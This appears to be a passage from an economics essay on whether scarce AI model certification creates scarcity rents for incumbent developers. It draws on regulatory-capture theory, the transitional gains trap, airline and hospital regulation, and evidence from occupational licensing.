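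Even a year may be an overestimate. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months, and that none of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. The pace has not slowed since. According to the dates in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days. If certification had delayed Fable 5's release by three months while work on Fable 5.1 continued, Fable 5.1 would have been ready before Fable 5 was released.

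Providers keep selling a model, usually at a lower price, after a better one appears, so the time it spends as the best model understates how long it earns revenue. Incumbents gain less from an approval queue if their own new models have to join it, but they would still be better off than an entrant with no approved models, because they could keep selling their older ones while they waited.

### Raising rivals' costs

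An expensive rule can keep a competitor out even where every review takes only a day. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why a dominant firm might want such a rule. When competitors' costs rise, they sell less and the price goes up. The dominant firm profits at once, even if no competitor closes, provided the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. If it instead tries to ruin competitors by cutting prices, it loses money immediately and may never earn it back. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

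A rule can apply to every firm and still hurt some more than others. One example, from the economist Oliver Williamson, is an industry-wide wage agreement in American mining. Higher wages hurt the small, labour-intensive firms more than the large, mechanised ones.

Certification can work in the same way because much of its cost does not depend on sales. Suppose the fourth developer is small and rents its chips, so a subscription costs it $50 to provide instead of $40. With all four certified, the price is $54. The small developer sells 4 million subscriptions and makes $16 million before paying for its certificate, or $6 million after. Each of the others sells 14 million and makes $186 million after paying for its certificate. Then the certifier demands more paperwork from every developer, and the annual cost of a certificate doubles to $20 million. That is more than the small developer makes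 from subscriptions, so it leaves. The price goes back to $55, and each remaining developer makes $205 million, which is $19 million more than before, even after paying for the extra paperwork.

Customers lose $45.5 million, but total welfare rises by $5.5 million because cheaper producers take over the small developer's sales. That gain would matter little if the small developer was about to cut its costs or had a better idea than the others. Hviid and Olczak (2016), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, found that higher fixed costs, including those from regulation, can raise a well-placed firm's profits in many kinds of market, even when its own costs rise as much as its rivals' or more.

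However, this strategy would reduce the incumbents' profits if the fourth developer were as efficient as the others. A certificate would have to cost more than $144 million a year to keep it out, and the incumbents would have to pay that too. Each would be left with less than $81 million, compared with $134 million if they let the fourth developer in. In this example, a costly uniform rule helps large firms only against weaker rivals, while a shortage of reviewers also protects them from equally efficient ones and costs them nothing as long as their own approvals are secure.

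Salop and Scheffman also pointed out that a firm gains less from raising a rival's costs when buyers are more willing to leave. If customers would go elsewhere at the slightest price increase, the firm gains nothing. The value of a scarce certificate in AI therefore depends on what else customers can use.

### What limits the rent in AI

Suppose a supplier that needs no certificate offered customers something just as useful for $50, in any quantity. Three certified developers could no longer charge $55. If customers preferred them at equal prices, they would sell a total of 50 million subscriptions at $50 and make about $167 million each before certification costs. A fourth approval would now reduce each developer's profit by about $42 million instead of $81 million. The fourth developer would take some of their sales but would not lower the price, so customers would gain nothing.

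Older models are the nearest substitute for a new one, because they usually stay on sale after it appears. Much of the demand is for models well short of the best. When Demirer and colleagues ranked the text customers sent through AI models by the models' measured intelligence, even the models at the 90th percentile were well below the best available. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. An approval queue for new frontier models would therefore produce rent mainly in programming and other demanding work.

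Open-weight models set another limit. According to Raschka, the best of them on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it at about 4.4 months. So a developer that waited three or four months for approval of a closed model might launch it against a roughly equal model that anyone could download.

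The downloadable model may well be cheaper too. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot offered the model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But Demirer and colleagues found that open models handled less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter, even though they cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Buyers evidently care about something the intelligence scores don't measure, perhaps reliability or support.

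Whether open-weight models remain a substitute also depends on the law. Mozilla reported that officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban, or a certification rule that covered open-weight models, would remove much of the competition that now limits what approved developers can charge.

Foreign suppliers matter for the same reason, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June offers a rough test. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracks each company's share of the text sent through OpenRouter. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% two weeks later. OpenAI's rose from 2.9% to 4.5%, and Google's fell from 8.7% to 7.3%. The Chinese company Z.ai gained the most, with its GLM models rising from almost nothing to 6.7%.

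These figures are only weak evidence that restricting one American developer mainly helped a Chinese one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model, four days after the withdrawal, and it would have attracted users anyway. Z.ai's gain was more than twice Anthropic's loss, so many of its users must have come from elsewhere. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable, so about half of the later fall only reversed a jump at the launch. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a bank or hospital that has built its systems around one supplier. Still, the figures suggest that approved American developers cannot count on gaining an excluded rival's customers. Foreign developers may also be short of computing capacity, as Moonshot was in July, though other companies can serve an open-weight model on their own machines.

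Finally, the rent depends on how hard the certified firms compete. If their models were interchangeable and they had spare computing capacity, competition between just two would push the price down to $40, the cost of providing a subscription, so a cap of three would create no rent. If they colluded, the price would be $70 however many there were. A fourth approval would then split the same $900 million among four developers instead of three, without benefiting customers.

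AI probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching a top model of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. Falling prices do not rule out rent, because costs have fallen too. Demirer and colleagues also found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet line mostly took usage from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on usage of other companies' models. If that is typical, an entrant takes less business from incumbents than the Cournot example implies, so incumbents have less to gain by keeping it out.

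### Formal models of AI markets

Recent formal models of AI markets are mostly about one developer's power over the companies that build products on its model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes a developer that sells access to its model and also competes with its customers, as Anthropic does by offering a programming tool alongside those other firms have built on Claude. Such a developer may profit by giving those firms slower or worse service, and is more likely to do so when its own product has a high margin and few customers would leave.

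Besanson extends the model to a developer that reserves its best model for chosen partners, using Anthropic's Mythos as the example. The developer gains more the further the reserved model's capability exceeds the public one's, and the larger the share of customers it shuts out. The gain lasts as long as the developer withholds the model. Besanson adds that a restricted release can still benefit society if the model endangers outsiders.

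This model has no certifier, so the developer decides when the shortage ends. It also has only one developer. In a market with several, a competitor could end one developer's advantage by releasing an equally good AI model, unless that AI model was still waiting for approval.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes a possible entrant that must pay to enter. If entry would be unprofitable, the incumbent charges the monopoly fee. This model describes a high compliance cost well, but not a shortage of reviewers, which can stop an entrant willing to pay. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models one developer supplying two competing firms and compares policies for helping consumers. Encouraging price competition between the two firms helps them only when computing or data preparation is relatively expensive, while computing subsidies help only when these are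 relatively cheap. No second developer can enter, so the model cannot show what another approval would be worth.

Other models cover safety but leave out the number of sellers. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study a vendor that must meet a certification requirement. The vendor does exactly as much visible work as certification requires, while its real safety work depends on how likely someone is to catch and punish a failure. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when customers are locked in and there are no independent audits. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding audits as well lowers it to zero. If they are right, a certificate that is hard to get could protect incumbents' profits without making their products much safer.

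Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models Cournot competition among firms that all buy from one AI developer. In the model, a minimum safety level makes the developer and its customers invest more in safety, but a very strict minimum reduces their profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy considers ordinary accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main argument for strict certification of frontier models.

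A 2025 model by Jagadeesan and colleagues comes closer to describing certification. By Tsoy's account, it lets a developer enter only if its AI model is safe enough compared with the others. It can describe a developer whose AI model fails this demanding standard, but because it doesn't limit the number of reviews, it can't describe one whose safe AI model is waiting for an examiner.

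## Why certified firms resist wider entry, and when they do not

In the subscription example, approving the fourth developer would save each existing customer $3 a year and cost each of the three incumbents $81 million. The customers' savings total $135 million, but few people would write to Congress over $3, and few would ever learn that a queue had raised the price. An incumbent with $81 million at stake can hire people to work full time on opposing the approval.

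The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in 1965. A successful campaign for lower prices benefits every customer, including those who did nothing for it, so each customer has a reason to leave the work to others. Three firms face the same temptation, but each gets a third of the benefit, and the other two will notice if one stops contributing.

Stigler (1971) built a general theory on this in *The theory of economic regulation*, proposing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He thought most industries would prefer entry control to cash, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. Similarly, according to Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, Alaska considered handing out its oil windfall in cash until officials realised that any American could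 move there and collect.

Stigler's theory attracted strong objections. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that businesses often fight new rules and lose, as many did over environmental regulation. ProMarket (2021) concluded that the theory explains poorly why regulation begins or ends, but is more useful for explaining what happens in between. That period is the relevant one here, because incumbents can want few certificates issued once certification exists, even if they never asked for it.

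Olson's argument does not apply to the fourth developer, which has more at stake than any one incumbent and a strong reason to lobby too. Incumbents can resist wider entry most easily when the potential entrants are small or don't exist yet.

### Why politicians stop short of full protection

*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) showed why a politician who wants to stay in office would not give incumbents everything they want, even though they are much better organised than their customers. The reason is easiest to see with numbers from the subscription example.

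With no rent, the price would be $40. Raising it to $41 would give the certified firms $59 million and cost customers $59.5 million, so the firms would receive almost all of what customers lost. Raising it from $69 to $70, the price the firms would charge if they colluded, would give them only $1 million more and cost customers $30.5 million. A politician who loses any support from angry customers has little reason to grant that last dollar. Peltzman's politician chooses a price between $40 and $70, where the support gained from another dollar of profit equals the support lost through the price increase needed to produce it.

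The same reasoning applies within an industry, because small firms also have votes and allies in Congress. By Stigler's figures, in 1959 the US government gave the smallest oil refiners import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8%. Politicians who restrict entry to AI may therefore exempt some small developers, and the largest incumbents may get less than they would if they wrote the rules themselves.

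Peltzman also hypothesised that regulators favour producers more in slumps and customers more in booms, but he thought this needed testing. When demand grows or costs fall, a politician can let profits rise and still give customers some of the gains. If the hypothesis is right, the rapid growth of AI makes tight restriction less likely for now, and pressure to protect incumbents would increase if their revenues disappointed investors.

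### The transitional gains trap

A restriction can keep its defenders long after the people who first profited from it have left. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) explains why. When a government starts a programme that favours an industry, the firms already in it gain. The price of the privilege then rises to reflect the whole expected benefit, so later buyers earn no more than a normal return. Ending the programme would still cause those buyers large losses.

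Suppose investors expect a shortage of reviews to bring each certified developer an extra $81 million a year indefinitely, and they want a 10% return. They will pay an extra $810 million for a certified developer. The founders sell at that price. The buyers then receive $81 million a year on the extra $810 million, which is the 10% they could have earned elsewhere. If the government now funds enough reviewers to end the shortage, the buyers lose the $810 million premium they paid, and the founders keep it.

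Tullock's own example was the taxi medallion, a transferable permit that some cities issue in limited numbers. A driver who borrows to buy one may end up no richer than a driver in a city without medallions, and would be ruined if the city gave permits to everyone. *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (Kay, 2004) concludes that this usually makes the harm from restrictive licensing irreversible.

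A new owner has no reason to fight harder for the privilege than the old one did, as a reader's comment on Econlib (2018) points out. Both would lose the same $81 million a year, and what the new owner paid is already spent, so it shouldn't affect how much it is worth spending on lobbying. But Tullock's argument only requires the second owner to fight as hard as the first while having a better claim to sympathy. Founders who lose a windfall are still ahead, but a pension fund that bought their shares at the full price is not, and politicians find it harder to take $810 million from pensioners than from founders.

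In principle, the entrant and customers could buy out the incumbents, because they gain more from the fourth approval than the incumbents lose. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that the trap persists because nobody can credibly promise to pay. A later Congress could stop the payments once the incumbents had given way. Another option is to compensate existing holders with additional licences, which Kay discusses using the example of Dublin's taxis. This needs no cash, but it gives the new places in the market to existing firms.

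The trap makes rents harder to detect. Because the share price already includes the rent, a certified developer may show truthfully that its shareholders earn an ordinary return on what they paid, even if customers are overpaying.

The longer investors expect the shortage to last, the deeper the trap. If they expected it to end after two years, they would pay only about $141 million for the same $81 million a year, and they would lose nothing unexpected when it ended on schedule. AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* notes that Tullock's main advice was to stay out of such traps. For AI certification, that means announcing from the outset that capacity will grow. The advice is most useful before companies have sold shares at prices that assume it won't.

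### Bootleggers and Baptists

Incumbents seldom have to defend scarcity alone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalls joining a White House office in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

His explanation comes from the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. The Baptists supplied a public argument that the bootleggers could hardly have made, and politicians could please both groups with one vote.

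The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere and that firms may share their concerns, but argues that the resulting rules burden small firms and entrants just as if the industry had lobbied for them directly. It recommends relying more on private standards and insurers.

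This reasoning moves too quickly from who supports a rule to what the rule does. A bootlegger profits from a Sunday closing law because people keep drinking, while a maker of fire-resistant mattresses profits from a ban on flammable ones because buyers switch to safer mattresses. Both sellers have selfish motives, but the mattress ban reduces burns while the closing law partly fails. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler for assuming, without showing, that the interests of industry and the public conflict. Sincere support doesn't show that a rule works either, since a sincere advocate can support a test that measures nothing useful.

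A dispute over the certifier's budget can separate safety advocates from incumbents who earn scarcity rents, even when both groups agree on the standard. If the government doubled the certifier's staff without changing any test, an advocate who wants dangerous models kept off the market would lose nothing and would probably be pleased, but an incumbent would lose some of its rent. The exception is an advocate who wants the whole field to slow down, because certification delays serve that goal.

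### How to keep approvals scarce without opposing safety

An incumbent that wanted fewer approvals could pursue that goal without arguing against safety, or even against certification. Each of the methods below also has a legitimate use.

| Method | Good reason for it | How it can protect incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the certifier's budget small | Public money has other uses | The queue grows while the standard stays the same |
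| Raise the standard but exempt existing products | Withdrawing products already in use can harm customers | Entrants pay for tests that incumbents skip |
| Choose the threshold at which review begins | Low-risk products do not need a full review | The threshold can catch rivals' products and miss the incumbents' own |
| Limit who may certify | A careless certifier would pass dangerous products | Incumbents can book the few certifiers in advance |
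| Object to applicants | A rival may have found a real flaw | Each objection takes up reviewers' time |

Grandfathering exempts existing firms or products from a new requirement. Carrigan and Coglianese note that it raises entrants' costs relative to incumbents', whatever the requirement is for. It also lets an incumbent ask for a very strict standard without paying to comply with it. In AI, the benefit would fade as the exempted models became obsolete, unless the exemption also covered their successors.

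Thresholds look more technical, which makes a self-serving one harder to spot. Stigler found a blatant case in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Trucks that served two or more railway stations competed with the trains. Texas and Louisiana limited them to 7,000 pounds but allowed 14,000 for trucks that served only one station, although a heavy truck damages a road equally in either case.

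Stigler also compared weight limits across the states and found stricter ones where railways made shorter journeys, on which trucks competed best. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that this pattern could reflect safety, because thinly populated states have both longer rail journeys and fewer people on the roads for a heavy truck to endanger. Their point weakens the statistical evidence but does not explain why the number of stations should matter. For AI, too, it is useful to ask whether a threshold tracks the danger or some feature that happens to distinguish the incumbents from their rivals.

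### Airlines and hospitals that could object to newcomers

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938, allowed incumbents to object openly. Before an airline could fly a new route, it had to prove that the public needed the service and that the airlines already flying it would not suffer substantial harm, according to *Airline Deregulation Is Working* in the AEI Journal on Government and Society. The Board usually allowed no more than two or three airlines on a route. It sometimes gave a new route to a financially weak airline, hoping to improve its earnings.

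By 1978 the Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines, its term for the large carriers. Six of the original sixteen had disappeared, and the remaining ten held 90% of the market, according to FindLaw. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that the Board had allowed fares as much as 50 to 100% higher than they would otherwise have been. Economists could make such comparisons because some airlines flew only within California, outside the Board's authority, and charged about half as much.

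Not all of that difference was profit. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that travellers could have saved more than $1 billion a year between 1969 and 1974 if the regulated airlines had operated like less regulated ones, with lower costs per passenger. Airlines that could not compete on price had spent much of the extra money on flying more seats than they could fill. A protected AI developer might likewise spend its rent on computing power and salaries. Its customers would then pay for the shortage even though its accounts showed little profit.

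A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, already certified airlines and aircraft for safety, so the Board was not protecting passengers from unsafe aircraft. When Congress opened the market with *Public Law 95-504* (1978), the Airline Deregulation Act, it told the Board to treat safety as the highest priority and to consider safety recommendations before authorising new services. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, acknowledge continuing worries about dominant airlines and unstable profits but find little reason to second-guess deregulation.

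Critics of AI regulation now cite the Board as a precedent. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson cites it to argue that leading developers want a federal approval process that start-ups could not get through. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Board asked whether the market needed another airline, and safety reviewers have no reason to ask that about AI models. The comparison would be much closer if an AI law let incumbents raise that question.

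The end of the Board shows that incumbents do not always win, and that it is possible to escape Tullock's trap. In 1975 a Board proposal that would have ended cheap transatlantic charter fares prompted Senator Edward Kennedy to hold hearings. The Board then set up a committee to review its own rules, and the committee recommended deregulation, according to Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. Yandle attributes the change to rising fuel prices, new aircraft, population shifts, published research and individuals such as Alfred Kahn, the Board's chairman. The airlines may also have had less to defend than the fares suggest, because they had already spent much of the rent on empty seats.

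Hospitals face a similar test in the many states with certificate-of-need laws. Before adding certain beds, services or expensive equipment, a hospital must get permission by showing that the community needs them. Existing hospitals can usually argue in the proceedings that it doesn't. Legislators adopted these laws mainly to control spending, on the theory that a hospital with spare beds finds patients to fill them. A 1974 federal law pressed states to have them, but Congress repealed it in 1986. There is little sign that the state laws have reduced total health spending.

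The laws' effect on quality is less clear. Surgical teams that perform more heart operations tend to lose fewer patients, so a state that limits the number of heart units might save lives by giving each unit more practice. Studies comparing death rates in states with and without the laws have reached conflicting results. Restricting numbers can improve safety in itself, but the benefit has to be demonstrated. For hospitals, the argument applies to difficult surgery and not to every extra bed.

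### Why slow reviews also hurt AI incumbents

A licensed doctor can practise until retirement without returning to the licensing board when new drugs or surgical techniques appear, so she has nothing to gain personally from a faster board. An AI developer would be in the same position under firm-level approval, which covers everything a company sells. Under product-level approval, it would need a review for every new model and would have to wait in the queue each time, so it would benefit from faster reviews.

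Suppose reviews take three months for everyone. Keeping the fourth developer out for that time is worth about $20 million to each incumbent. But each incumbent releases a new model every three months, so the queue keeps it selling its previous model. If the latest model would earn $5 million a month more, the queue costs the incumbent $60 million over a year. The incumbent loses overall that year if the latest model would earn more than about $1.7 million a month extra. It benefits from the entrant's first delay only once, while its own delays recur for as long as it keeps improving its products.

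This calculation overstates the loss if every developer waits equally long, because part of what a better model earns comes from customers of the other incumbents. It understates the loss if customers can move to an open-weight or foreign model that needs no review. A company whose approved model is already the best might welcome a delay to all new releases, including its own, because nobody could overtake it, while a company in third place would strongly oppose the same delay. Since the lead in AI has changed hands every few months, few developers can count on being ahead when a queue forms.

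Earlier regulated industries also found delay expensive. Stigler cites an estimate that the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay, made natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state. Yandle describes how protection can become a burden when technology changes. AT&T had long enjoyed a protected telephone monopoly, but the rules that came with it barred the company from newer fields with more growth and profit. Telephone technology took decades to outgrow those rules, but an AI developer could reach that point within a few releases.

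An incumbent would most like slow reviews for newcomers and quick ones for itself. If it acts on its commercial interest, it should therefore put less effort into keeping reviews scarce in general than into getting a fast lane for its own models, a trusted status that reduces the checks on them, or firm-level approval that covers future releases. Any of these would bring back the doctor's position. Firm-level approval would also worsen Tullock's trap, because investors would pay far more for a lasting permission than for the approval of a model that will be out of date in a year.

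These privileges can be justified. A developer with a record of finding and reporting its own models' flaws may need less supervision than an unknown one, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest of the queue. In that case, a fast lane shortens the wait for entrants too. But a new model can have abilities that none of its predecessors had, and the developer's good record is weak evidence about those. A fast lane can also lengthen the wait for other applicants if the certifier staffs it with reviewers from the general queue.

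### What would count for or against the rent explanation

A company might support a strict standard to protect its rent or because it is worried about dangerous models, so we can't infer its motive from its support. We can't infer it from a request for quicker reviews either, since any company waiting for a review wants it sooner. The following observations are more useful.

| Issue | Counts for the rent explanation | Counts against it |
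|---|---|---|
| More reviewers, same tests | The incumbent opposes them although others would pay | The incumbent offers fees that would speed up everyone's reviews |
| Timing | It turns against new capacity soon after getting its own approval | It holds the same position before and after |
| Fast lanes | It wants them reserved for established companies | It accepts published criteria that a newcomer could soon meet |
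| Higher standards | It wants exemptions for its own models that pose the same danger | It agrees to have its existing models tested again |
| Objections to rivals | Its objections rarely reveal a real flaw but often cause delay | Reviewers confirm most of the flaws it reports |
| Share prices | Incumbents' shares fall on news of extra capacity | Their shares rise, or do not move |

An offer to pay fees is weak evidence of good faith if every applicant must pay the same large amount, since that can drive out small rivals. Supporting fees that rise with a developer's revenue would be more convincing. A company might also change its position after approval because the review taught it something about the dangers, so the change is stronger evidence of self-interest if the company cannot say what it learned.

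Share prices have one advantage over what a company tells Congress, which is that investors are betting their own money. If Tullock is right, news that the certifier will hire more reviewers should reduce the value of incumbents with a lasting approval by the amount of rent investors had expected. The same news could raise the share price of a developer that needs approval for every model, because its own releases would come sooner. The test works only if the hiring surprises investors and no other important news comes out that day, which is unlikely in AI.

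## Evidence from occupational licensing

Nobody can yet observe what a scarce AI approval is worth, but economists have spent decades studying licences for electricians, lawyers and taxi drivers. About one in five employed Americans holds an occupational licence, according to *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). States issue most of these licences and often differ on which jobs need one, so researchers can compare people who do the same job under different rules.

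### Pay and the number of workers

Kleiner and Soltas used survey answers collected from 624,723 workers between 2015 and 2018 to calculate the share of workers in each occupation and state who reported a government licence. For example, Texas licenses opticians and Louisiana does not, so they could check whether opticians do better in Texas, after allowing for general differences between the two states and for how opticians fare nationally.

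"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that licensing a whole occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduces employment by 29%. These figures are probably a little too high, because some licensed workers told the survey that they had no licence. Customers pay more, but they also value the work more, which offsets about 80% of the price increase. Higher wages compensate workers for only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Overall, licensing reduces what workers and customers gain from the occupation by about 12%, with workers bearing 70% of the loss and customers 30%.

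In Kleiner and Soltas's economic model, workers can lose from licensing even though their pay rises. A licence is a period of training that anyone may complete, so people keep entering the trade until the higher pay is no longer worth the time. Most of the extra pay therefore covers a compliance cost and isn't a scarcity rent. The exception is workers who were already in the trade when the law took effect and were grandfathered in, because they get the higher wage without the training. Kleiner and Soltas note that this fits the support that existing workers often give to licensing.

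Their results apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes doctors and lawyers. When they extended the trend in their data to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated that licensing raises what customers will pay by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer.

A pay premium doesn't prove a rent, even in a profession with a hard exam. *Estimating the Returns to Occupational Licensing* (Bamieh, Cintolesi and Pagliero, 2026) compared law graduates in Turin who narrowly passed the written bar exam at their first attempt with similar graduates who narrowly failed. Those who became lawyers because they passed earned about €20,000 (50%) more a year, and the gap lasted throughout the 23 years of data. But almost all the gain went to the highest earners, and lawyers' incomes varied twice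 as much as those of other law graduates. Bamieh and colleagues concluded that the premium compensates lawyers for risk.

Part of their case against a rent is that lawyers' total revenue did not fall in places where the number of lawyers rose. That test assumes clients buy the same amount of legal work whatever the price. If clients buy more when prices fall, revenue can hold steady while rents shrink. In the subscription example, approving a fourth provider costs the three incumbents $243 million a year, yet the industry's revenue rises slightly, from $2,475 million to $2,496 million. Their stronger evidence is that Italy has an unusually large number of lawyers and lets candidates retake the exam as often as they like, so there may have been little scarcity to profit from.

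The cleanest test of scarcity would be to issue more licences without changing anyone's skills. Bamieh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Blanchard, Fleitas and Malfetano of a reform in Uruguay that came close to this. The government licensed accounting students who were already working, without requiring more training, and existing accountants' earnings fell by about 9%. That is a reasonable estimate of the rent those particular licences had protected.

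American accounting is a contrasting case. States began requiring new certified public accountants to have 150 hours of university credit, which usually means a fifth year of study. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reports that fewer people entered the profession and that those who did earned more. They were no more likely to be promoted than accountants who qualified under the old rule, and they left public accounting sooner.

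International comparisons show a similar premium but provide less evidence about its cause. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) found that, across 44 countries, licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. Some of that difference is probably due to skill that the surveys did not measure.

### The price of a taxi medallion

New York's taxi medallions allow a more direct measurement of scarcity rents, because owners can sell them. Each medallion covers one yellow cab, and the city has issued roughly 13,500. Drivers need a separate licence, so a medallion is not evidence of a driver's skill. Buyers pay for the right to operate a cab in a market that the city has closed to anyone without a medallion.

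The average price of a New York taxi medallion peaked at $1.32 million in 2014, according to city sales data in Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. A buyer who wanted a 10% return had to expect the medallion to earn $132,000 a year after paying for the car and driver, or hope to resell it for more.

Easy credit and the hope of resale may explain much of the peak in New York taxi medallion prices. According to the NYU Marron Institute's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force*, the city set up the task force after newspapers reported alleged misconduct by medallion sellers and lenders. The highest prices are therefore better evidence of what buyers believed than of what a medallion could earn. Fare increases also raised prices during the 2000s, according to Business Insider's *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have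 lost*.

Uber and Lyft then began selling rides in cars that needed no medallion. By November 2014 the price of a New York taxi medallion had dropped 17%, as WNYC reported in *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014). One medallion sold for $241,000 in March 2017, according to CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?*, and the average price fell to $79,106 in May 2021, during the pandemic. A year later the average had recovered to $137,330, still 90% below the peak.

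Medallions lost most of their value because passengers found a substitute that the limit didn't cover, not because the city issued many more of them. AI customers might also turn to a substitute if open-weight models stayed exempt from certification. Many of the people ruined were drivers who had borrowed to buy medallions near the peak price, as one would expect from Tullock's account of transitional gains.

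### Whether licensed work is better

There is little sign that licensing improves the quality of home improvement work, which might have justified higher prices. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. The data covered more than a million requests for work in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. Customers could see whether the site had verified a tradesperson's licence, but their choices depended more on reviews. In states and trades with stricter licensing, customers had fewer tradespeople to choose from and paid more, but they did not leave better reviews and were no more likely to use the site again.

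These measure satisfaction well but are poor measures of safety. A customer can tell whether the lights work and whether the electrician was polite, but not whether the wiring will start a fire in ten years. A fire could also harm her neighbours, who don't review the electrician. Farronato and colleagues have good evidence that licensing adds little to what customers already learn from reviews, but they don't rule out that it prevents accidents.

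An average can also hide an improvement among the worst practitioners, whom a minimum standard is meant to remove. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) looked for this among American schoolteachers in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*. They scored the strictness of every state's licensing from 1991 to 2007 by combining 37 kinds of requirement, then matched the scores to a survey of 26,280 teachers. They measured a teacher's quality by the selectivity of the college he or she had attended.

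Critics of strict teacher licensing feared that it would drive away the best candidates, who have other careers open to them, while supporters expected it to remove the weakest. Among secondary teachers, a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness raised quality at the 10th percentile by 0.14 standard deviations. Average quality rose and quality at the 90th percentile fell, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. There was no detectable effect among elementary teachers.

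The improvement came only from rules that made future teachers take more courses in subjects such as mathematics and English. Exams and background checks cost candidates and states money but had no reliable effect on this measure of quality. Larsen cautioned in SIEPR's *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers* that the study does not measure how well anyone teaches.

The best evidence that licensing can protect people comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require licences for midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared deaths from pregnancy and childbirth before and after these laws, using states without a new law as a control group. The laws reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%. Early in this period, about 700 American mothers died for every 100,000 live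 births, so the laws saved roughly 50 lives per 100,000 births.

Hygiene was improving everywhere in those years, and states with midwife licensing might also have been quicker to teach doctors and nurses to wash their hands. If so, deaths from other infections should have fallen too. Anderson and colleagues checked deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth and found no such pattern.

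Midwifery was an unusually good case to study. Most women gave birth at home with one attendant, so a death could be traced to one person's care. And before these laws, anyone could work as a midwife. Most modern studies look at small rule changes in trades that already have many rules, where the worst practitioners may have left long ago. Like the midwifery laws, a first licence for frontier AI would introduce licensing where there was none.

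These laws saved lives, but the doctors who campaigned for them had a commercial interest in them. They competed with midwives, and many wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, the infection that caused nearly half of maternal deaths, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence to defend themselves with.

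### Letting a profession set its own standard

The economist Hayne Leland explained in 1979 how a minimum standard can help a market and why sellers shouldn't set it. Akerlof's used-car example illustrates both points. In it, owners value their cars at anything from almost nothing to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, but no cars are sold because buyers cannot judge quality.

If an inspector bars every car worth less than $500 to its owner, a price of $1,500 will draw out the cars worth between $500 and $1,500 to their owners. These are worth $1,000 on average to their owners and $1,500 to buyers, so buyers will pay the price. Half of all cars now sell, where none did before. A standard of about $667 is better still, because every car above it then sells, at $2,000.

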